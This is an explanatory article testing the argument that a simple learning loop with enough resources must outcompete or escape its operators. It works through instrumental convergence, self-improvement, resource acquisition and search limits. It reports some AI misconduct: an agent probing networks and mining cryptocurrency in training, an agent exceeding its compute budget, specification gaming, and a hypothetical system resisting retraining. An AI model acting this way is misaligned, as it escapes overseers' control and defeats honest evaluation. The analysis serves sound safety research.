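# Does a simple goal-directed learning loop with enough resources inevitably become uncontrollable?

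## The argument, its premises and where it comes from

A learning loop is a process that repeatedly proposes a change, scores the result against a target, and keeps the change if the score improves. Plant breeders ran such loops by hand for thousands of years. Engineers now run them on computers, which can rapidly try changes to the shape of a machine part, the settings of a chess program, or the code of an AI system.

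One argument in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, is that such loops are dangerous however simple they are at the start. According to this argument, a loop with a fixed target and enough space, time and energy will either stop improving or come to outcompete the people who run it. It would not need malice, or even a representation of itself, to outcompete them.

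The argument combines ideas from statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers writing since the mid-twentieth century, and no single text sets it out. Most of these writers had in mind a machine that reasons about the consequences of its actions, which a simple learning loop does not do. Much of the dispute is about whether conclusions about such a machine also apply to the loop.

### The loop

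In plain pseudocode the loop takes five lines:

```
current = starting version
while resources remain:
    candidate = change(current)
    if score(candidate) > score(current):
        current = candidate
```

Suppose `current` is a chess program with 2,000 numerical settings. The procedure `change` nudges one setting at random. The procedure `score` has the nudged program play 1,000 games against the same opponents each time and counts its wins. The loop keeps the nudge if it increases the number of wins and otherwise undoes it. Here `score` is the target, and it is fixed because the loop never rewrites it.

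The loop as written can't improve itself or acquire more resources, although the argument ascribes both abilities to it. Self-improvement means a change that makes the loop better at finding later changes. The loop can't make such a change because `change`, the procedure that proposes nudges, is outside `current`, the part that the loop may alter. The program gets better at chess, but its method of proposing nudges stays the same unless somebody moves `change` into `current`. Resources also come from outside the loop. A candidate could increase them only by acting in the world while it runs, which a chess program that can only output moves cannot do.

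Resources are whatever the loop uses up or occupies: computing power, energy, matter, money, access to other systems, space and time. The operators are the people or organisations that run the loop and supply its computers and energy. The loop outcompetes them if it wins resources or outcomes that they also want, even if neither side knows they are competing. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives the example of the Neanderthals, who disappeared from Europe within about 6,000 years of modern humans arriving. Hall thought it inescapable that modern humans had outcompeted them for game and habitat, but acknowledged that specialists dispute the cause.

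A system is uncontrollable when its operators can no longer stop, correct or confine it without unacceptable losses. This can happen even while its power switch still works. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012), quotes a 1970 illustration of this by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined a very intelligent machine that recommends who should operate it and recommends high pay for them. It picks older men who have no fear of losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots.

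Being outcompeted by a system is different from losing control of it. A trading program can take most of the profit in a market from a firm's human traders, and the firm can still switch it off. A computer worm is uncontrollable if nobody can clear it from every machine, though it may achieve nothing its author wanted.

### The premises

With those terms in place, the argument has seven premises:

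1. The loop keeps what scores better.
2. With enough resources, it either goes on improving or stops.
3. If it goes on improving, its improvements come to include self-improvement.
4. They also come to include resource acquisition, which means obtaining computing power, energy, matter, money or access beyond what the operators granted.
5. Resources are finite, and the operators need them too.
6. A loop that goes on improving eventually wins the contest for them.
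7. None of these steps requires a self-model, meaning an internal representation of the system as one object in the world that can be changed, copied or switched off.

The conclusion is that a loop with enough resources either stops improving or outcompetes its operators.

Premise 1 only repeats the definition of a learning loop, except that the loop keeps what *scores* better, and scores depend partly on luck. If the old and new chess programs are equally good and each wins half its games on average, the new one will still finish 20 or more wins ahead about one time in five.

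Premise 2 is true by logic alone. Let *s*ₙ be the score after *n* rounds, and let ε be the smallest gain that anyone would call meaningful. Either every round *n* is followed by a later round *m* with *s*ₘ ≥ *s*ₙ + ε, and the loop goes on improving, or there is some round *n* after which the score never reaches *s*ₙ + ε, and the loop has saturated. One of these must hold because each is the denial of the other, and the same is true of any endless sequence of numbers. The threshold ε keeps negligible gains from counting as improvement. A score that runs 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rises for ever without reaching 1, but after the seventh round all the remaining gains add up to less than 0.01, and most people would say that such a loop has finished.

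A truth of this kind gives no information about loops, and it is easy to infer more from it than it supports. It is exhaustive only if "stops" covers every way of stopping, including the operators ending the run. If "stops" means only saturation, there is a third possibility, which is that the loop is still improving when its budget is cancelled. So anyone who uses the argument to predict a loss of control has to add a premise, missing from the seven, that the operators will not or cannot end the run in time.

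The argument therefore depends mainly on premises 3 to 7. The usual reason given for premise 3, self-improvement, is that a better searcher finds better results. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts this as a tendency but qualifies it heavily. Intelligence takes time, storage and processing, and an agent that doesn't need more of it for its goal and situation may do better with less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Natural selection, the closest thing in nature to a learning loop, favoured a loss of intelligence in this animal.

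The case for premise 4, resource acquisition, is that most goals need physical and computational resources, and more resources usually permit better outcomes, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). This allows for exceptions, and several researchers have since built formal models to find out how extensive they are. Premise 4 can also hold where premise 3 fails. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on a thought experiment described below, allows for a machine that never improves its own intelligence but takes over a heavily automated society using some fairly narrow trick. Showing that self-improvement runs out quickly would therefore weaken the argument but not refute it.

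Premise 5 combines the claim that resources are finite, which is close to a fact of physics, with the much less certain claim that the loop and its operators will seek the same ones. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) lists writers who rejected the second claim or its consequences. Frank Tipler held that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Mark Waser and Hall expected such machines to prefer cooperation and trade. Premise 6 requires comparing how fast the loop and its operators improve, since operators improve too, often with the loop's help, and a loop can keep improving forever while falling further behind them. Growth models from economics and computer science bear on that comparison.

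Premise 7 makes all the other premises apply to more machines but doesn't add a step to the argument. Without it, the argument would apply only to machines that can represent themselves as things in the world, and the five lines of code above don't describe such a machine.

### Three readings of "inevitably"

People who call loss of control inevitable can mean that it follows logically, that it becomes certain as resources grow without limit, or that it is likely in practice. Different evidence would settle each claim.

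The argument fails as a claim of logic, as a toy case shows. Let `current` be a string of digits, let `change` add one random digit to the end, and let `score` count how many digits from the start agree with the decimals of pi. The loop keeps a new digit only if it raises the score, which happens only when the digit is correct. On average the string grows by one digit every ten tries, for as long as somebody supplies storage and time. The loop never becomes better at guessing and never touches anything its operators did not give it, so premises 3 and 4 are both false of it. Bostrom also uses the decimals of pi as an example, but he argues that a superintelligent *agent* with the final goal of calculating them would have reason to acquire unlimited resources. Both systems have the same target, but only Bostrom's contains something that chooses actions by their effects on the world.

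A defender can correctly answer that real-world storage is finite, so the pi loop will stop, which is one of the two permitted outcomes. But in a finite world every loop eventually stops, including one that has consumed everything within reach. Even the expanding superintelligence that Bostrom describes stops once the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried the remaining matter out of range. "It stops or it outcompetes its operators" is therefore true of everything. The statement becomes informative only if it specifies whether the loop saturates before or after it is strong enough to outcompete its operators.

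The limit reading starts from a sound mathematical argument. If `change` has at least some small probability *p* of proposing any given program on any given round, the chance that a particular program has not turned up after *n* rounds is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So with unlimited rounds the loop will eventually propose a program that improves itself and seizes resources, and it will keep that program if it scores better than the current one. But *n* may have to be enormous. A program of 1,000 bits is about as long as a short text message, yet a process that guesses bits at random needs around 10³⁰¹ tries to find a particular one. For comparison, the observable universe holds about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real loops do enormously better because they build on earlier successes, but that works only where the intermediate steps also score better, and no theorem guarantees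 that they do. The limit reading is also in tension with premise 5, which requires resources to be scarce. Both can hold only if the resources needed to make the outcome nearly certain are less than the resources that exist, which is an empirical question.

Insofar as the written sources support any of the three claims, nearly all of them support the last, that the outcome is likely in practice. Bostrom's thesis is that certain intermediate goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so he accepts that a drive might be counteracted.

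In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out a related argument in numbered steps and looks for gaps. One gap concerns the strength of the pressures that push a system towards single-minded pursuit of a goal. These pressures are finite, and nobody has measured how strong they are or how much single-mindedness a disaster would require. Identifying a pressure therefore does not show that it will be enough within any particular time. Grace illustrates this with a scale of systems that all aim to hold one room at 68 degrees. At one end is a thermostat. Further along is a thermostat that also works the windows, and much further along is a system that buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire. Very few of the systems on this scale threaten anyone.

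In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are just as cautious. They do not assume that future systems must seek power or escape control, and they ask for a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each step from a local failure to a catastrophe. Premises 3, 4, 5 and 6 each need such an argument too. Evidence that loops can improve themselves does not by itself show that they take resources, and a loop that takes a little computing time without permission has not overcome its operators' efforts to control it.

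### Where the ingredients come from

The oldest part of the argument is the idea of self-improvement. According to lukeprog's timeline, the mathematician John von Neumann argued in the late 1940s that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become "explosive". Good drew the practical conclusion in 1959 that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one.

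The best-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The passage, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, adds that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Good's conclusion assumes a machine that is already better than every human designer. A loop that makes small random changes to settings starts far below that level, and Good's reasoning does not show how it would get there.

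For a long time the evidence favoured the branch of premise 2 on which the loop stops. In 1955 John McCarthy and colleagues listed self-improvement among the topics for the Dartmouth conference, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. Hall, writing in 2007, saw half a century of failure. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their programmers had defined beforehand. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest, but they too stalled after a promising start. Researchers saw this so often that they coined the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. Hall agreed that many particular programs could not improve without limit, but doubted that this was true of all possible programs. Hall argued that science as a whole has kept learning with no apparent limit, and that a machine as capable as a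 human could in principle be copied to form a scientific community.

Resource acquisition entered the argument through a story from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the story from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. In the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine consumes the whole solar system, and the idea is credited only "possibly" to Minsky.

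The hypothesis has since been proved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that a group of independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof checkers by the following day. The catastrophe in Minsky's example did not happen. This does not refute Minsky, because his machine needed more computing power than it had been given. It does show how much depends on the resources a goal turns out to require, and a proof is also a goal that can be completed.

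The Alignment Forum entry on the paperclip maximiser traces the idea to a mailing-list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it into print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In his version, a well-meaning team mistakenly gives a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips, a goal with no end point, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Most readers took the story to be about people who give a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky later said he had meant that people might give a machine one goal while its internal workings settled on another that looks arbitrary from outside. This distinction matters for a learning loop because the `score` that the operators write determines which candidates survive, but not what a surviving candidate will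 do in situations the scoring never covered.

Omohundro came nearest to stating the argument for systems of every design. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the example was a chess robot that resists being switched off because it could then play no more chess, and that breaks into other machines and copies itself so that it can play more. Omohundro applied the argument to systems built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. All of them would try to acquire "space, time, free energy and matter", because having more of these helps with almost any goal. A genetic algorithm is plainly a learning loop, but Omohundro had defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A genetic algorithm that adjusts chess settings does not take such actions, so it fits the definition only if we assume it has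 already produced something that does. Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the general idea its current name, instrumental convergence, meaning that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources.

A system trained by reinforcement learning receives a numerical reward for good results, and a clever one might seize the source of the reward and reward itself. This would not necessarily make it harmless. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, remarked that even a system that rewards itself may seek free energy, space and time. The reward has to keep arriving, and the machinery that delivers it needs power and protection.

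Premise 7 has the least support in earlier work. Omohundro expected nearly every self-improving system to model itself carefully, because changing its own workings without understanding them would be too risky. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm went further in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, writing that the reinforcement learners of their day might never become superintelligent, because they did not model themselves and so could not protect or improve their own hardware.

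## Searching a fixed space and acting on the world

According to premises 3 and 4, a loop comes to improve itself and take resources. Whether it can do either depends on what it searches through. Some loops search a fixed set of candidates, such as numbers or chess moves, none of which could be used to obtain a computer. Others choose between actions and score them by what happens in the world afterwards.

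Newton's method for solving equations is a closed search. To find the square root of 2, it starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with (*x* + 2/*x*)/2. Starting from 1, it produces 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.414216, and after five steps it has all the digits that an ordinary computer number can hold. Adding a line that keeps a new guess only if its square is closer to 2 makes it a learning loop. The loop even recovers if somebody changes the guess to 50 halfway through, because the following steps head back towards 1.41421. But it can't stop anybody unplugging the computer, because it can only produce another number, and a faster computer would only produce the same digits sooner.

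*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) makes a related distinction between two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can try any candidate and score it, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world and cannot retry. A chess program does both. It plays each game once and cannot take moves back, but it picks each move by searching an internal model of the board. Natural selection also searches, but it tests its candidates in the world, by whether they survive. Demski was unsure that the distinction sorts systems cleanly, and suggested that it may instead sort ways of analysing them. For learning loops, the useful distinction is whether candidates are scored in an internal model or in the world.

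### Why a chess engine makes no plans to obtain computers

In any position *s*, the rules of chess allow a set of legal moves *A*(*s*), typically about 35 of them. For each move the engine builds a tree of replies and counter-replies, applies an evaluation formula to the positions at the ends of the branches, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best option. It then plays

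move = the *a* in *A*(*s*) with the highest *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*)

where *n* is the number of positions it has time to examine and *Q*ₙ is the value it works out for each move. More computing power raises *n*, which makes *Q*ₙ more accurate, so the engine plays better. But *A*(*s*) does not depend on *n*. With unlimited computing power the engine would play perfect chess, and it would still be choosing from the same 35 or so moves.

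The engine would certainly benefit from more processors. Even with the standard shortcut for skipping bad branches, looking one half-move further ahead takes about six times as much computation at best. Its moves can also affect the world. For example, a sacrifice might impress a sponsor, who then buys the team a bigger computer. But the engine doesn't favor a move for this reason, because *Q*ₙ depends only on positions on the internal board.

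Unlike the engine, Omohundro's chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* breaks into computers and robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. The engine differs from the robot in its actions, its training signal and its model of the machine it runs on. Changing these one at a time shows what each contributes to the difference in behavior.

Suppose the programmers add one action to *A*(*s*), an operating-system command that uses up a turn, leaves the pieces where they are, and gives the engine a larger share of the processor. The engine's internal board doesn't represent the processor, so the search evaluates the command as a pass. Passing is nearly always worse than the best move, so the engine would rarely choose it. The exception is zugzwang, a position in which every ordinary move makes things worse and the player would do better to pass. There the engine would choose the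 command because it works as a pass, not because it provides more processor time.

The training signal is different if the engine is put inside the learning loop described earlier, which changes one setting at random and plays 1,000 games to score the result. Suppose one setting determines whether the engine issues the command before each game. If the extra processor time raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, the changed version will outscore the old one in about 99 comparisons out of 100, and the loop will keep it. The search can now find the option of taking processor time because the scoring happens on a machine where the command works, even though nothing in the engine or the loop represents a processor. The programmers can prevent this by limiting each side to a fixed number of positions per move instead of a fixed number of seconds, so that extra processor time wins no games.

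The route can exist even if nobody adds a command. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system usually shuts down a program to free some, and not always the program that used it up. Suppose a game-playing network controls how its own search tree grows. If it grew the tree very wide early in a game, and this happened to shut down other programs, it would have more memory for the rest of the game and would play better. Training could then reinforce this behavior, unless somebody had capped the network's memory. This example is hypothetical, but an evolutionary search once produced a tic-tac-toe player that won by making the board so large that rival programs crashed.

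The loop finds such tricks only by trying them. It would not find bank robbery this way, because no random change to a chess engine's settings produces a successful robbery. The robot can find it because its map contains banks, money and the computers that money can buy. Searching that map can rank a plan highly before anyone tries it.

Today's AI agents have some of what the robot has. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents the task of raising another model's test scores, usually with a budget of $500 for paid services such as training and testing. The agents wrote and ran code, so they weren't limited to a short list of actions. They could check their remaining budget at any time, and raising it to $1,000 improved the result in three of the four cases tested. One agent made model calls outside its compute budget, so extra computing power was among the candidates its search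 could find.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes training a coding agent called ROME. During training, the cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had instructed the agent to do either. A chess engine could not have done this even with a thousand times as much computing power, because it can only choose chess moves, and those can't open a network connection.

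### A dangerous answer from a system that wants nothing

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, argues that building a system that only answers questions and takes no actions may not be a sufficient safeguard. The essay tells a story about a language model with no wants and no memory between answers. Its longest stretch of connected thought is equivalent to about ten seconds of a person's, and it can identify itself as a language model only because those words appear in its prompt. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short script that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

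The user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed. (As printed, it misspells one of its variables, so it would have asked for code to carry out a blank suggestion.) It might have placed a dozen orders or sent thousands of emails. Or one of the calls to the model might have identified the poor coordination among the many copies and produced code to fix it, after which the scripts spread to every machine they could reach and one branch shut down the rest. The model gave a good answer to the question without aiming for any of this, and setting up an optimiser is a good answer to a great many questions. Forbidding particular answers would not help much, since a model forbidden to call itself can suggest calling a different model.

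A simpler program makes it easier to see which assumptions this argument depends on. Suppose a program only finds the member of a set *Y* that scores highest under a rule *S*, prints it and halts. If *Y* is the set of legal moves in a chess position, the program prints a chess move. Now let *Y* be all scripts of up to 100 lines, and let *S* be an accurate forecast of how many paperclips the user will have tomorrow if the script runs. If a script that copies itself to ten more computers and orders paperclips from all of them would get more than a script that orders from one, *S* ranks it higher. So the program may well print a script that seizes other people's machines, even though the program has no desires and halts after printing.

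Veedrac is right about this program, but the danger comes from a set that includes harmful scripts and a score that correctly forecasts their effects in the world. Such an accurate forecast would be remarkable, and nothing in the five-line learning loop supplies one. Somebody also has to run the script. In the story the user declines, and Veedrac accepts that declining would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it. This safeguard is weaker still when code runs without a person reading it first, as it does for the agents in RSIGym.

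The language model in the story also differs from the program. A model that has learned to predict human text should mostly give the kinds of answers people give, which rarely include the best possible one. Veedrac concedes that nothing had optimised the model to give answers so much better than those it trained on. The story therefore depends on the model's skill extending far beyond its training. This would be more plausible if the model had also been trained with rewards for better answers, a method developers now use widely.

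In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictional dialogue, the researcher John Wentworth says the problem lies in how hard the search is, and that people wrongly attribute it to the AI that makes the decisions. On this view, a system that only prints plans has the same problem as one that acts on them, because most plans powerful enough to achieve something very hard also do damage.

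Difficulty alone can't explain why some searches are dangerous. The search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about as hard as searches get, and in November 2026 it led Alpöge and Claude to a proof that a computer could check. In *Superintelligence 16*, an online discussion of Bostrom's views on AI tools, one comment read Bostrom as holding that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. A participant replied that a constraint solver, a general tool for finding values that satisfy a list of conditions, runs powerful searches and that no agent seems likely to emerge from them. A solver that schedules school lessons returns only a timetable, however long it runs. By contrast, good plans for founding a hugely profitable company involve money, staff and computers. Nobody has shown how hard a task must be, or how closely tied to the world, before its best solutions become dangerous.

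### The loop's target and the product's goals

A loop and the system it produces can have different targets, even in chess, but the argument also treats them as one thing with one target. The loop adjusts a chess engine's settings to win more games, while the engine chooses moves to maximise an evaluation formula, which gives perhaps nine points for a queen and something for a well-protected king. The two targets usually favour the same moves. But if taking a pawn leads to a slow defeat that lies beyond the engine's search, the engine takes the pawn, because the position scores well on its formula, which doesn't include the number of wins.

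Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* finds this two-level structure in many places. A slow outer process, such as bankruptcy or natural selection, tests against reality and trains a faster inner process, which learns from far fewer examples but may optimise the wrong thing. For instance, a firm can use software to minimise its planned costs and still go bankrupt because the plan left something out. The software keeps minimising planned costs until the market removes the firm.

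The loop does not force the inner aim to match the outer one. If two chess engines play the same moves in all 1,000 games, the loop scores them equally, even if one would take over the network when given a command line and the other would sit idle when given the same access.

The product may not have an aim in any useful sense. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* summarises a scheme by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which distinguishes systems by what they do when they are used. A direct optimiser looks for the best option on the spot, as a chess engine does when it searches a tree of moves. An amortised optimiser applies a fixed function that it learned earlier, as a strong player does when recognising a good move at a glance. The summary describes these as two ends of a spectrum, with humans and other sophisticated systems somewhere between them.

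Many researchers think that trained systems are mostly amortised, meaning that they carry out habits that raised their score in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation came before a good result, which does not by itself make the system want good results. On this view, a system trained to build better systems has learned particular ways of doing so, and it may not look for new ones when those stop working.

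The evidence from current models is against a pure version of this view. Specification gaming means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in models from all the frontier AI companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased it substantially, and so did letting the models reason for longer. Longer reasoning would help a model search for ways to beat the test, but it would not obviously make a fixed habit more frequent. The researchers had no access to the companies' training environments, so they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training instils. In most of their tests at least one model rarely cheated, so training doesn't always have this result.

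By the time these models exploited their tests, the loop that trained them had finished. They seem to have learned something like "pass whatever check is present", which is close to the loop's target but not identical to it. Omohundro anticipated part of the problem with the example of a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is a higher count, it can increase the number without playing, but it has no reason to do so if its goal is to win games. However, the training loop uses only the count, which both goals raise during training.

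### Whether the product has one fixed goal

Much writing on AI risk assumes that if a trained system pursues anything, it will pursue one final goal that never changes and use all its abilities to serve that goal. Omohundro's chess robot fits this description. It would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. This explains why a system that already has a fixed goal would try to keep it, but not why training would produce such a system. Humans far surpassed other apes in general ability without having one fixed goal. Their goals change over a lifetime, and they often welcome the change. The question matters for safety because an AI whose goals can change might be open to persuasion, while one with a fixed goal would treat attempts to change it as interference.

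One argument for fixed goals starts from consistency. Omohundro imagines somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will travel in circles, spending time and energy to end up in the same place, and other people can make money from it. Competition and natural selection gradually remove only the inconsistencies that a competitor currently exploits, but Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to also remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. However, this argument supports being consistent at any one time, and goals that are consistent at each moment can still change. For example, a person can live for chess at 20 and for gardening at 50 without having circular preferences at either age.

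A better argument is that stable goals make a system more effective at changing the world. Imagine a machine that can push a boulder one metre a day, and whose goal is to move it north on even days and south on odd days. After 100 days the boulder is back where it started. A machine whose goal is always to move it north has moved it 100 metres. So the systems that have large and lasting effects will tend to be those with stable goals. The first machine also has a reason to make its goals more stable. On any given day, preventing the next switch would further that day's goal, and both goals might be better served if the machine settled on a compromise and kept to it.

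This argument is persuasive about which systems end up influential, but less so about which systems a training loop produces, because the loop keeps whatever scores well on its tests. An AI assistant that kept pursuing last week's request would score badly this week, so training favours assistants whose goals change with their instructions. A defender of fixed goals can answer that such an assistant has a single fixed goal, which is to follow instructions. Both descriptions fit its behaviour in training. They imply different behaviour only when something other than an instruction might change the assistant's goals, such as an argument or further training.

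Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, which he regarded as rare. A system might delete parts of its goal that take up a lot of storage and that it never expects to need. It might add a preference for retaliation to deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds the case of a system so poor that it accepts payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products.

Others doubt that having a goal means maximising a single quantity. Richard Ngo, in *On Goal-Models* (2026), proposes that intelligent agents have goal-models, which represent how they want the world to be, just as a world model represents how it is. He calls the idea inchoate, since he does not know exactly what a world model is either. He also suggests that people's outermost loop may be a control process, guided by a sense of who they are. If he is right, a person is in this respect more like a thermostat, which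 corrects departures from a setting, than a chess engine, which looks for the highest-scoring move.

### Which premises need a shared target

Premises 1 and 2 are about the loop's scores, so they hold whatever the product's goals. Premise 4, resource acquisition, is less secure, because the usual argument for it assumes that the system seeks a higher score and will therefore seek resources that would raise it. A product with some other goal may still have a use for resources, and so may one whose goals keep changing, since money and computing power help with most goals it might have next. The loop can also directly favour taking resources, as in the example of the processor command, if doing so raises the score in the tests. None of these reasons applies to a product that has only habits and learned them in tests where there were no resources to take.

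Premise 5 also depends on the product's goals, which determine whether it will seek resources that its operators need. Premise 3, self-improvement, depends on them too when the product does the improving. An AI agent that works on its successor will improve whatever it is trying to improve, which may not be the loop's score. The RSIGym results do not show how far such a process can go, because Meng and colleagues measured gains within single runs and left open whether the improved systems would be better at the next round of research.

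Premise 6 has the biggest problem. It assumes that the loop is the only competitor and keeps improving until it wins. But a product with a stable goal of its own has reason to stop the loop, because the loop's next change might replace that goal, just as a liking for checkers would dilute the chess robot's goal. The product might refuse further changes or behave in tests in ways that avoid them. Its operators would then have a system that the loop no longer improves and whose goal nobody chose. They might still lose control of it if it were already capable enough, but premise 6 gives no reason to expect that it would be.

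## When and why a learning loop stops improving

Premise 6 holds only if the loop keeps improving, but loops stop improving for several reasons, and extra computers help with only some of them. A loop may have reached the highest score its target allows. It may be stuck at a version that no small change improves, or have more candidates than it could ever try. Its feedback may contain no new information about the world. Or it may have improved everything it can change, while a part it can't change limits its score.

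### Finding a string of 100 bits

Suppose a loop has to find a secret string of 100 zeros and ones. In each round, `change` flips each bit of the current string with a 1 in 100 chance, so one bit flips on average. `score` counts the bits that match the secret.

A random starting string has about 50 wrong bits. When *k* bits are wrong, the chance of flipping exactly one of them and nothing else is *k* × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about *k*/270. The next improvement therefore takes about 270/*k* rounds. These times add up to about 1,200 rounds from *k* = 50 down to *k* = 1, but rounds that fix several bits at once bring the average down to a little over 1,000.

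The loop stops when it reaches 100, the maximum score, but it slows down long before that. The first correction takes about five rounds and the last about 270, because a random flip is less likely to hit an error when fewer remain. The loop works the same way throughout. Shrinking gains are therefore normal even in a loop that is on its way to a perfect score, and do not alone show that there is an obstacle.

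A flawed test can also make a loop seem to have reached its limit when it has not. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, wrote a program to score software repairs and first tried it on 50 repairs they knew were correct. It wrongly rejected 23 of them. They corrected the main faults before using it, but a loop scored by the original version would have seemed to stop improving with almost half the tasks unsolved.

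Now suppose that the complete secret string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. A string with 99 correct bits scores the same as one with 50, so no method can beat guessing. Even a searcher that never repeats a guess needs about 2⁹⁹ tries on average, half the number of possible strings. At a billion tries a second, that takes 20 trillion years. The five-line loop would do far worse, because it keeps only changes that raise the score. It would stay at its starting string until one round flipped all of the 50 or so wrong bits and no others. The chance of that in any given round is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

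A local optimum is a version that scores higher than every similar version but lower than some very different one. For example, if the score again counts correct bits, but the string with every bit wrong earns 1,000 points, the loop still climbs to 100 and stays there. Reaching the better string would mean flipping all 100 bits in one round, and the chance of that is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, so faster computers would not help. A loop that also kept some worse versions and built on them would be more likely to escape many local optima, though hardly more likely to escape this one.

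Most real tasks fall between the two ways of scoring. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a programming agent as a string of bits, each standing for a small capability or design choice. A task depends on *k* of the bits, and the agent solves it only if all *k* are right. If *d* of the agent's *L* bits are wrong, its chance of solving a task is ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)ᵏ. An agent with half its bits wrong solves half of the tasks that depend on one bit, 3% of those that depend on five, and about one in a million of those that depend on twenty. To start improving, a loop therefore needs some tasks that a poor version of the agent can already solve.

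Landauer's bound gives a sense of how much energy blind guessing would need. Under this bound, erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, though real computers use vastly more. If each try erases only one bit, trying all 2¹⁰⁰ strings takes at least 3.6 billion joules, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as an American household uses in a month.

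With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings, and the minimum energy rises to 6 × 10⁶⁹ joules. Converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would yield roughly 10⁷⁰ joules, and ten more bits would put the search far beyond that. A computer near absolute zero would need about a hundredth of the energy, and one that never erased anything could in principle avoid the bound, but it would still have 10⁹⁰ strings to try. A quantum computer could reduce this to around 10⁴⁵ steps, which is still far too many to run. Yet if the score counts correct bits, the simple loop finds a 300-bit string in about 4,000 rounds. The energy needed therefore depends mostly on how much information the score gives about imperfect versions.

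### Feedback that adds nothing new

The loop succeeds in the first version of the puzzle because the secret string exists outside the loop, and each score reveals a little about that string. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) considers a system that receives nothing from outside. An agent learns inside the system, and an outside observer judges the agent's performance but can't send anything in.

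Schaul argues that such an agent can master any skill the observer cares about if three conditions hold. The feedback inside the system must be informative and stay consistent with the observer's judgment. The agent's experience must keep covering everything the observer cares about. The agent must also have enough memory and computing power, though Schaul expects this limit to matter less if computing power keeps growing.

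In Schaul's example, the observer cares only whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis. On its own, this feedback would be hopeless, like the score that rewards only the complete secret string. But the system also contains a proof checker and a stock of other theorems and conjectures, and the agent earns a point for each one it proves for the first time. It can invent smaller results to use as steps. In the example, the agent's proofs accumulate until they include the one the observer wanted. The proof of November 2026 did not test this idea, because it came from a mathematician and a model trained on human writing.

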